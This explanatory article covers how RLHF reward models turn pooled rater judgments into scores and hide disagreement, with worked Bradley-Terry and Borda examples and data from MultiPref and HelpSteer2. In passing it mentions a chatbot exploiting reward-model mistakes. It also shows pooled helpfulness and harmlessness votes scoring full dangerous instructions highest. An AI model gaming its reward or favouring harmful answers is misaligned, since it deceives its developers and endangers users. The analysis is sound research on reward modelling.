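# Detecting contested responses and competing objectives from the spread of judgment a reward model predicts

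## Reward models and the raters behind them

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's response to a prompt roughly as a human judge would. To train a chatbot with one, developers collect people's judgments of the chatbot's answers, fit the reward model to those judgments, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

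Most reward models give each response a single number, although people judge responses differently. They disagree, for example, about how long an answer should be and whether a refusal is prudent or silly. Some newer reward models therefore predict a range of judgments for each response. Their designers hope that a wide range will identify responses that people disagree about, or responses where two aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, conflict. Whether it does depends a good deal on the reward model's training data.

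### From judgments to a chatbot

Reward models are trained on judgments from raters, who may be people or models standing in for people. Raters can score one response at a time, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers mostly train on comparisons, partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Many rating interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, but developers usually discard that information before training and keep only which response won.

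A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, then train the whole model to fit the raters' choices.

To train the chatbot, developers then have it write responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With enough training, this process would favour text that exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from a frozen earlier version of itself. Raters take no part in this stage. Their judgments reach the chatbot only through the reward model's scores, so it receives no information about the raters that the scores leave out.

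In many projects the rater is now a language model. Anthropic introduced this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model picked whichever of two responses better fitted a written principle. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, a human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment costs under a cent. Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as less noisy but more biased, and adds that the leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Developers commonly set an AI rater's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero so that its verdicts vary less. This makes the training data more consistent, but it also makes the verdicts a poor guide to how much people disagree.

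### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which holds that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a rater picks A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, since only the gap counts, so a score has no meaning on its own. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so scores are not comparable across prompts.

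Training works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the choices. For one comparison it is

loss = −log P(the response the rater chose)

With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is 0.58 at a gap of 1, 0.69 at a gap of 0, and 0.86 at a gap of 3, where the model greatly overestimates the chance that a rater chooses A. Training therefore pulls the gap towards 1, where the predicted chance matches the share of raters who chose A. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this loss as standard.

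The assumption holds up fairly well on average. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how often raters preferred the higher-scoring response at each size of gap. For reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments, the observed rates followed the formula closely. Reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the gap implied.

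When raters score each response separately, the reward model can instead learn to predict the rating directly, with squared error as its loss. Wang and colleagues train their models this way. Either method produces a single-score model, which gives one number per response or one per quality rated.

### Hidden context

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who the rater is, what instructions they were following, or whether they were tired. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these factors hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input.

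Their opening example concerns raters with different needs. A company builds a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Customers from poorer families prefer these answers, while customers from richer families, who are the majority, prefer others. The reward model is trained on the prompts, answers and choices, but not on customers' incomes.

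Hidden context can also be the criterion a rater was told to use. If half the raters are told to pick the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, and the developer pools their choices, the combined data doesn't show which instruction led to each choice. The two criteria are competing objectives when they rank the same responses differently, as they will when a prompt asks for something dangerous.

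Finally, raters' choices are noisy. A rater may have a settled view of both responses and still click on the wrong one, judge hastily, or waver between two answers of similar quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent this as a random error, drawn anew each time, that the rater adds to the true value of each response. They count this error as "context", which is a slightly odd use of the word but lets them treat careless raters and raters with firm, opposed views in one framework.

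In that framework, u(a, z) is the value of response a in hidden context z, and the response with the higher value wins in each context. The chance that a beats b in the pooled data is the average of these wins across contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. The reward model has access only to that average, not to the results in individual contexts.

A's 73 wins out of 100 in the earlier pair could have different causes. Every rater may mildly prefer A but waver, picking it 73% of the time. Or 73% of raters may firmly prefer A while the others just as firmly prefer B. Or all the raters may agree with one another completely, but 73 were told to judge helpfulness, on which A wins, and 27 were told to judge harm, on which B wins. A developer might ignore the dissent in the first case, offer users a choice in the second and decide which aim takes priority in the third. The pooled data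 are the same in all three cases, 73 votes for A and 27 for B without names or instructions attached, so a Bradley-Terry reward model will learn a gap of about 1 each time.

More data of the same kind does not solve this. As long as each comparison comes from a freshly drawn context, the records depend only on the average win rates, so they would look the same whether z stood for a person, an instruction or a passing mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using such comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can always recover the ranking of responses by their average value across contexts.

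The pattern of wins across many pooled comparisons can still give some evidence of how widely judgments of a response vary, though not of why they vary. If half the raters think a response is superb and half think it worthless, it will win about half its comparisons against both weak and strong opponents, whereas a response of middling quality would usually beat the weak ones and lose to the strong ones. Reward models with a predicted spread, meaning an estimate of how widely judgments of one response will range, depend on this evidence.

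### Three datasets

Three collections of human judgments supply most of the evidence on whether the trace is strong enough to use.

Bai and colleagues built HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, from crowdworkers' conversations with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness conversations, the workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

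HH-RLHF is very good for testing whether a reward model can detect competing objectives, but poor for testing whether it can detect disagreement between raters. The criterion behind each comparison, helpfulness or harmlessness, is known, so a researcher can pool the two parts of the dataset, hide the criterion from the reward model and check whether the model's predictions reveal it. Only the worker having the conversation judged each pair, except in a side check of about 320 comparisons, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time.

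*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments of every pair. Two come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, out of a pool of 227 raters. Raters could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or clearly better, and they also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. To imitate typical RLHF training data, the experiments in *ResponseRank* keep one of the four judgments at random and ignore the others.

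Raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 scored responses instead of choosing between them. For each prompt, they rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. (Wang and colleagues record the scale as 0 to 4, while later work often describes it as 1 to 5.) At least three people rated every response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, from a workforce of about 1,000.

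The public version of HelpSteer2 is of limited use for studying disagreement because much of the disagreement was filtered out. Wang and colleagues wanted clean training data, so they kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. They then removed any prompt on which the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which was about 10% of the samples. Their contractor also removed the ratings of people who consistently disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and these checks, and to 0.791 after the final cut. Some of that improvement surely came from removing careless ratings, but a rater with consistent and unusual tastes would fail the same checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect individual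 preference instead of misunderstanding.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual judgments behind both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with the help of the datasets' creators. Their version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including the ones that the public version leaves out.

### Why one judgment per response is not enough

A researcher can't check a reward model's prediction that people will disagree about a response if only one judgment of it is on record. With four judgments, as in MultiPref, the researcher can at least see whether the raters split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) turns the votes on each pair of responses into a fraction and uses that fraction as the target for its reward models.

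Four votes are still not many. If every rater would choose A 73% of the time, all four will agree on only about 29% of such pairs. The result is the same if 73% of raters firmly prefer A, the others firmly prefer B, and the four raters are picked at random. So repeated ratings can show that judgments vary, but the votes alone do not establish that a response is contested, meaning that raters judge it differently for lasting reasons. Establishing that requires asking the same rater twice, following each rater across many pairs, or reading the responses to work out what the raters disagreed about. Noise is a serious concern. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Those tasks did not involve comparing chatbot responses, so the figure is only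 a rough guide here.

All of this is expensive, and most preference data comes with one anonymous judgment per pair, so a reward model that could find the disagreement by itself is appealing. In his December 2023 talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described this as the main use of the method he and his colleagues had proposed, and said developers should re-examine their data where the predicted spread is wide. The value of this advice depends on whether a model trained only on pooled judgments can predict where people disagree.

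## What makes a response contested

Any test of whether a reward model can detect disagreement needs a rule for which disagreements count. The rule should count lasting differences between people but not misclicks.

A response is contested if people who judge it under the same instructions reach clearly different verdicts and would keep them on a second look, even after reading what the others noticed. Their disagreement then comes from taste, values or their reading of the task. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that datasets should keep such differences instead of discarding them. Xu and Jurgens make a similar distinction between systematic and random sources of disagreement.

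The condition about instructions excludes splits that come only from competing objectives, since any two raters with the same instructions would then agree.

Whether a response is contested also depends on who judges it. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's crowdworkers with its expert raters. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Each group had only two people per pair, so some of that 9.2% must come from which individuals happened to judge the pair rather than from a difference between the groups, and it is hard to know how much. The two experts who judged each pair also disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

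### Checking whether a disagreement lasts

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, propose a way to measure lasting disagreement over a pair of responses, A and B. Each rater has a leaning, m, from −1 for someone who would always pick B to +1 for someone who would always pick A. The paper calls the variance of m across raters persistent disagreement.

In the earlier pair, A got 73 of 100 votes. If all the raters waver, each has m = 0.46 and the variance of m is 0. If they form two firm camps, the variance is 1 − 0.46², or 0.79. Two different raters disagree 39% of the time in both cases, but a wavering rater who answers twice also contradicts themselves 39% of the time, while a firm rater never does. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which raters disagree with each other, minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves, always equals half the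 persistent disagreement.

This method needs a lot of data. In the simulations, each pair had 512 ordinary judgments and up to 64 repeats, far more than MultiPref or HelpSteer2 has, so in practice the method is better suited to estimating averages over many pairs than to judging single pairs. It also assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, so raters who remember their first answer will seem to have firmer preferences than they do.

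Few studies have retested people who compare chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the participants were judging answers to their own past questions. Still, the result suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement in preference data comes from people wavering, especially when their preferences are slight.

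### Four things that look like contested responses

**Agreed ties.** Sometimes raters agree that two responses are equally good. If the interface forces a choice, they will split about evenly, and their votes will look like those of two firm camps. Even on the pair with 73 votes for A, as many as 54 of the 100 raters could have had no preference, if the other 46 all preferred A and the 54 split equally. A tie button mostly solves this, and raters do use it. *ResponseRank* reports that about 26% of MultiPref judgments are ties. Average ratings of single responses are ambiguous in the same way, since a 3 out of 5 may come from raters who all gave a 3 or from a mix of 1s and 5s.

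**Slips.** A slip is a verdict that the rater would take back. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found a practical way to identify slips in a task where people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later they read all the explanations, with no names attached, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if its own writers rejected every explanation they had given for it. Raters stood by 89% of their explanations, but 38% of the items contained at least one error. With the errors removed, the items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so plenty of real disagreement survived. (All the items came from a collection that earlier raters had disagreed about, so these rates are probably higher than usual.)

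**Responses raters cannot judge.** Raters may lack the knowledge to assess a response, and their ratings will then vary for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Wang and colleagues removed prompts with code or in languages other than English from HelpSteer2 because they did not expect their raters to be competent in them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a successor dataset, gave raters the option "Neither response is valid" and dropped every pair that at least one rater marked that way. This rule is blunt because it may discard pairs that people disagree about, such as one where a single rater thinks neither response is valid and two others readily pick a winner.

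**Prompts with two valid readings.** An ambiguous prompt can lead to contested responses, but not every response to it is contested. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a server for the database program PostgreSQL. In one response, the chatbot describes itself as a robust, scalable server. In the other, it prints a command line and waits for input. Raters who wanted a working imitation and raters who wanted a character will disagree about both responses, so both are contested. If the chatbot had instead asked which the user meant, every rater might have found that reasonable, in which case the response would not be contested.

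### Contested responses and diverging pairs

Most of the evidence on disagreement concerns pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, they subtracted one response's rating from the other's and counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

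By this test, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A stricter test requires each response to have at least one rater who significantly prefers it. HelpSteer2 has the higher share of pairs that pass the stricter test, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref.

A pair can diverge even when neither response is polarising. If half the raters give A a 4 and B a 2, and the other half do the opposite, their preferences are strong and opposed, but nobody has given either response a 1 or a 5. Two polarising responses can also form a pair that doesn't diverge. If both contain nearly the same controversial advice, some raters may give both a 1 and the rest give both a 5, so every rater calls the pair a tie. A count of diverging pairs can therefore overstate or understate how many responses are contested.

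### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues read through diverging pairs from both datasets and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | Which valid reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
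| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether caution is called for | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the chatbot should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply versus refuse | Whether to help or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse versus refuse | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
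| Errors | Mistakes and garbled output | Whether there is an error and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. A long answer with headings, for example, may divide them on both length and format.

The researchers developed the categories on 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when only identical lists of causes counted as a match, and 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping lists. This is respectable for such a loosely defined task, but the samples are small, and a share of 4% or 5% represents only a handful of pairs.

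A more serious worry is that the coders were guessing at other people's reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had raters explain their own labels partly because later explanations by outsiders may not match the raters' actual reasons. A coder who sees a long answer beside a short one is likely to write down "verbosity", even if the rater disliked a sentence in the fourth paragraph.

Even so, miscoding seems unlikely to overturn the main result, which is that most disagreement is about ordinary matters of style. Multiplying the shares by the frequency of diverging pairs shows that raters disagreed over length in about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, but over whether to comply or refuse in only about 2% and 1%. Looking only for morally controversial responses would therefore miss much of the disagreement. For example, a filter for sensitive topics would pass over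 a question about hot pot and a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", both of which led to diverging pairs.

Moral disputes still make up a noticeable share of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, where safety accounts for 16% and disputes between two refusals for 20%. In one dispute between refusals, a user asks why Latinos are privileged, and both responses reject the premise in different tones. HelpSteer2 has no pairs in either category, probably because its prompts come mostly from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, whereas some of MultiPref's come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The shares depend heavily on what users asked.

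### How widely the ratings spread

Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements over comparisons between responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of single responses in the unfiltered release of HelpSteer2, to justify a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of scores. The helpfulness ratings span at least two points on the five-point scale for 43% of responses, form separate clusters for 28%, and are polarised, with both low and high scores, for 24%.

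With three to five raters per response, a single stray score can create a "cluster". If each rater had a one-in-ten chance of giving a stray score, 27% of responses with three raters would have at least one. These percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on how many responses are contested to that degree.

The figures for correctness, 42%, 28% and 24%, are nearly identical to those for helpfulness. If the spread came from taste, we would expect it to be smaller for correctness, which should be less subjective than helpfulness. Some raters probably miss errors that others catch. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness when they built HelpSteer2, so raters may be letting their overall impression influence both scores. The correctness ratings therefore add little independent evidence.

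In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. This is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 39%, presumably because the 46% includes pairs with only slight preferences. By contrast, raters were unanimous about harmlessness on 87% of pairs. Most prompts in a general dataset involve nothing dangerous, so four raters can easily agree that neither response is harmful. The 87% is therefore little evidence of whether people agree on the minority of prompts that do raise a question of harm.

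Studies with larger panels confirm that people disagree about responses to harmless questions. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs, using open-ended prompts with many possible good answers. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other.

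Jiang and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy, which is high when ratings are spread evenly over the options. Entropy is a poor measure of polarisation because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. If half the raters give a response a 1 and half give it a 5, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between 3 and 4. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have an entropy of 2.3 bits. Variance suits this purpose better. It is 4 for the split between 1 and 5, 2 for the even spread, and 0.25 for the split between 3 and 4. Researchers who use different measures can therefore disagree about which responses are the most contested, even when they have the same ratings.

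### Three hard cases

One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline altogether, and the other lists some acceptable methods. Both responses are probably contested, because some raters will think the list endorses cruelty, others will find the refusal preachy, and neither group is likely to change its mind after reading the other's reasons. If the raters had split only because some were judging helpfulness and others harmlessness, the pair would show competing objectives instead. MultiPref can help distinguish the two cases because its raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Zhang and colleagues classify this pair under safety, though "comply versus refuse" would fit nearly as well, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the 5%.

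In another MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Raters diverge on this pair, but probably neither response is very contested. A rater who likes short answers may find the long one slightly tiresome but still perfectly good. A comparison records which answer won, so small differences in taste can produce firm and opposite choices. A preference about length may also depend on whether the rater is in a hurry that day, so asking the same people again would be particularly useful here.

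The hardest case is an error that only some raters notice. A HelpSteer2 prompt asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group, and one response recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. Raters who know the mathematics will mark it down and others may not. Both groups would give the same ratings if asked again next week, so repeat questions alone would classify this as lasting disagreement. But the response isn't contested under the definition above, because the raters who missed the error would presumably change their minds once someone pointed it out. It would be contested if everyone saw the error and some thought it hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues put both situations in one category, so some of the 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 that involve errors may not be contested.

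Showing raters each other's reasons is a better test of whether a disagreement is genuine than asking them twice, but it can also fail. In the *VariErr NLI* experiment, one rater judged that a text pricing newspaper inserts at "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted the claim that they can cost $5. The rater later withdrew this judgment, although two of the other three raters thought the rater's explanation made sense.

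## How a single score hides disagreement

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from the votes, which look the same whether raters are indifferent or firmly divided. If 100 raters split 50-50 over two answers, the model will learn to score the answers equally, even if half the raters think A is excellent and B useless and the other half think the opposite. The developer can't tell from the equal scores whether the raters cared about the choice.

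Real datasets contain many responses, and each response's score has to fit its results against all of its opponents at once. The resulting scores follow an old voting rule.

### Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the voting rule now called the Borda count in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them, and the candidate with the most points wins. For a reward model, the Borda count of a response is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from the comparison data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the judgments, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts.

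The proof rests on what happens at the best fit. Raising a response's score slightly will increase the loss if the model already predicts too many wins for it, and reduce the loss if the model predicts too few. At the lowest loss, each response's predicted average win rate must therefore equal its actual one:

average over opponents c of 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of c)) = Borda count of a

The left side rises steadily with a's score, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

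Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also note that the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model free to give every response its own score. A real reward model has few comparisons per prompt and must generalise from them, so Borda count only approximates what it learns.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three responses. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that solve the equation above, with c set to 0.

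| Response | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Response a beats b and c in 60% of comparisons each, while b beats c in 90%. Counting a response as tied with itself, a's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.57, and b's is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.60. So b gets the top score, although a's average value is more than twice b's and a majority prefers a to each of the others. The reward model predicts that 54% of raters will choose b over a, when 60% choose a.

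Response a loses because it is polarising. The 60% who like it rank it first and the other 40% rank it last, whereas nobody ranks b last. The 60% value a at 10, but they would have voted the same way if they valued it at 3.1, because that is still above b's 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, a response's Borda count is its percentile among the responses in each hidden context, averaged over the contexts, so it doesn't depend on how far ahead of the others the response is.

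Whether this is a flaw depends on the case. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours compromise responses that no group strongly objects to, and that critics have long accused it of favouring bland ones. In the college admissions example, Borda count gives too little weight to poorer students, who gain a lot from hearing about Pell Grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If the 60% who like a best pretended to prefer c to b, b's count would fall to 0.40 and a would win.

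A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Without c, a would rank first, because 60% of raters prefer it to b. Adding near-copies of c would help b further, since b beats c more often than a does. Halpern and colleagues think this is a particular problem for chatbots, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested how often a ranking depends on which options each one is compared with. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, treated the answer options as responses, and estimated how much different groups of people valued each option. They then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed for 136. The values were estimated from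 survey answers, and nobody compared the options in pairs, so the result is only suggestive about chatbots.

### A helpful but harmful answer

The same arithmetic applies when the hidden context is the instruction a rater followed. For example, a user might ask for something dangerous, with three possible responses: full instructions, vague instructions, and a refusal. Half the comparisons come from raters judging helpfulness, who prefer the full instructions to the vague ones and the vague ones to the refusal. The other half come from raters judging harm, who prefer the refusal to either set of instructions and split evenly between the two sets because both give away the dangerous steps.

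In the pooled data, the refusal wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the other two responses, and the full instructions beat the vague instructions in 75% of comparisons. The most dangerous response, the full instructions, therefore gets the highest Borda count, at 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the refusal and 0.42 for the vague instructions. The Bradley-Terry model scores the full instructions 0.34 above the refusal, which implies that 58% of raters prefer them, although the votes between those two responses are tied.

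The raters judging harm may think the full instructions are catastrophic, but each of their votes counts only as one win for the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues give much the same explanation for why a reward model trained on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data sometimes prefers a harmful answer.

The harmful response doesn't always score highest, though. If the vague instructions were replaced by a ruder refusal that both groups liked less than the polite one, the polite refusal would have the highest Borda count, at 0.67. So how a pooled reward model scores a harmful response depends partly on which other responses the developer collected.

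### When a single score ranks responses correctly

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average value across contexts under certain conditions. A response's error is the difference between its value in one context and its average value. The result holds if the errors of all the responses are independent and follow the same distribution, and if small differences between errors are possible. Two responses then differ only in their averages, so the one with the higher average is more likely to be preferred over any given third response.

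A single score handles careless raters fairly well. If people misjudge every response by about the same amount, their mistakes bring the scores closer together but don't change their order.

Contested responses break the condition because people's judgments vary much more for some responses than for others. In the three-response example, the standard deviation of the values is 4.9 for a, 0.6 for b and 0 for c. The single score is therefore least reliable as a measure of average value in the cases where a developer would want to know about the disagreement.

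### What comparisons cannot recover

A better training method would not fully solve this, since no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses two responses, a and b, and two equally common kinds of rater, all of whom value a at 0. In the first case, half the raters value b at 3 and the rest value it at −1, so its average value is 1 and it is better than a. In the second case, half value b at 1 and the rest at −3, so its average is −1 and it is worse than a. The votes split 50-50 in both cases, so any method that learns only from the votes must rank the responses the same way in both and will be wrong in at least one.

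This proof assumes that raters always pick the response they value more. If each rater instead chose at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, stronger preferences would produce more consistent choices. Response b would then win 61% of comparisons in the first world and 39% in the second, and a reward model would rank it correctly in both.

Even when customers choose less consistently the weaker their preferences are, comparisons can favour the answer with the lower average value. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 10 to the 20% of customers from poorer families and −1 to everyone else. The average value is 1.2, so a chatbot that aims to maximise average value should mention it. The poorer customers choose the answer with the grant almost every time and the others choose it 27% of the time, so it wins only 42% of comparisons. A population in which every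 customer preferred the other answer by 0.34 would produce the same 42%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any continuous model of how raters choose, provided the data are anonymous and there are at least two responses and two kinds of rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, cites a related proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. Rankings presumably help because each one links several choices by the same person.

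### Score gaps and verdicts in practice

These proofs concern idealised models, but Zhang and colleagues studied trained ones. They built several single-score models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and measured the gap between the two responses' scores in 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They also tested an LLM judge, a language model that reads two responses and either names a winner or calls a tie. Developers often use such judges to compare chatbots.

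The table shows the score gaps for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings, with each response's ratings combined into one, and the share of pairs on which the judge picked a winner. An "agreed preference" is a pair where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and an "agreed tie" is a pair most raters called a tie.

| Type of pair | Score gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
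|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences both ways | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging pairs much like agreed preferences. This is slightly too strong, because the gap of 1.22 for diverging pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed ties and agreed preferences, so the reward model does separate diverging responses somewhat less. But the gap grows to 1.34 when raters strongly prefer opposite responses, whereas it would need to shrink to signal disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that using a small gap to detect diverging pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

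A reward model will often give very different scores to two responses that strongly divide people, perhaps because such responses tend to be very different from each other. A refusal and a detailed answer, for example, will differ on whatever features the model has learned to score.

On MultiPref, the LLM judge named a winner as often on diverging pairs as on agreed preferences. It named a winner on only 43% of ties, so it could recognise some of them. On HelpSteer2, it was less decisive about diverging pairs in general, but not about those with strong preferences both ways.

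When three of four raters prefer one response, a judge asked to predict the majority should pick that response. But its verdict looks the same whether all four raters agreed or one strongly objected.

The judge also favoured particular ways of handling contested requests. Zhang and colleagues found that, in diverging pairs from MultiPref's harmlessness prompts where one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches are reasonable, but a benchmark that relies on such a judge will penalise a chatbot designed to ask.

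### Training on vote shares

The fault may lie in reducing the votes to one label before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take the majority vote on each pair, which gives a 3–1 split the same label as a 4–0 one. With enough data, a Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, known as the Copeland rule. In the three-response example, this rule would rank response a first, as average value does, and would still rank the answer about the Pell Grant last, since most customers prefer the alternative.

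The obvious remedy is to train on the share of raters who preferred each response, rather than on the majority label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found smaller score gaps in the models trained on vote shares. Training on a 3–1 split moves the gap towards 1.1, whereas training on the majority label increases it without limit.

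Smaller gaps can lead to better predictions. Fang and colleagues measured the average squared error of predicted probabilities on a benchmark called PPE-P, where always predicting 50% would score 0.25. With MultiPref as the training data, the model trained on vote shares scored 0.236 and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, which is worse than always predicting 50%. On a second benchmark, RewardBench, the majority-label model did slightly better than the vote-share model.

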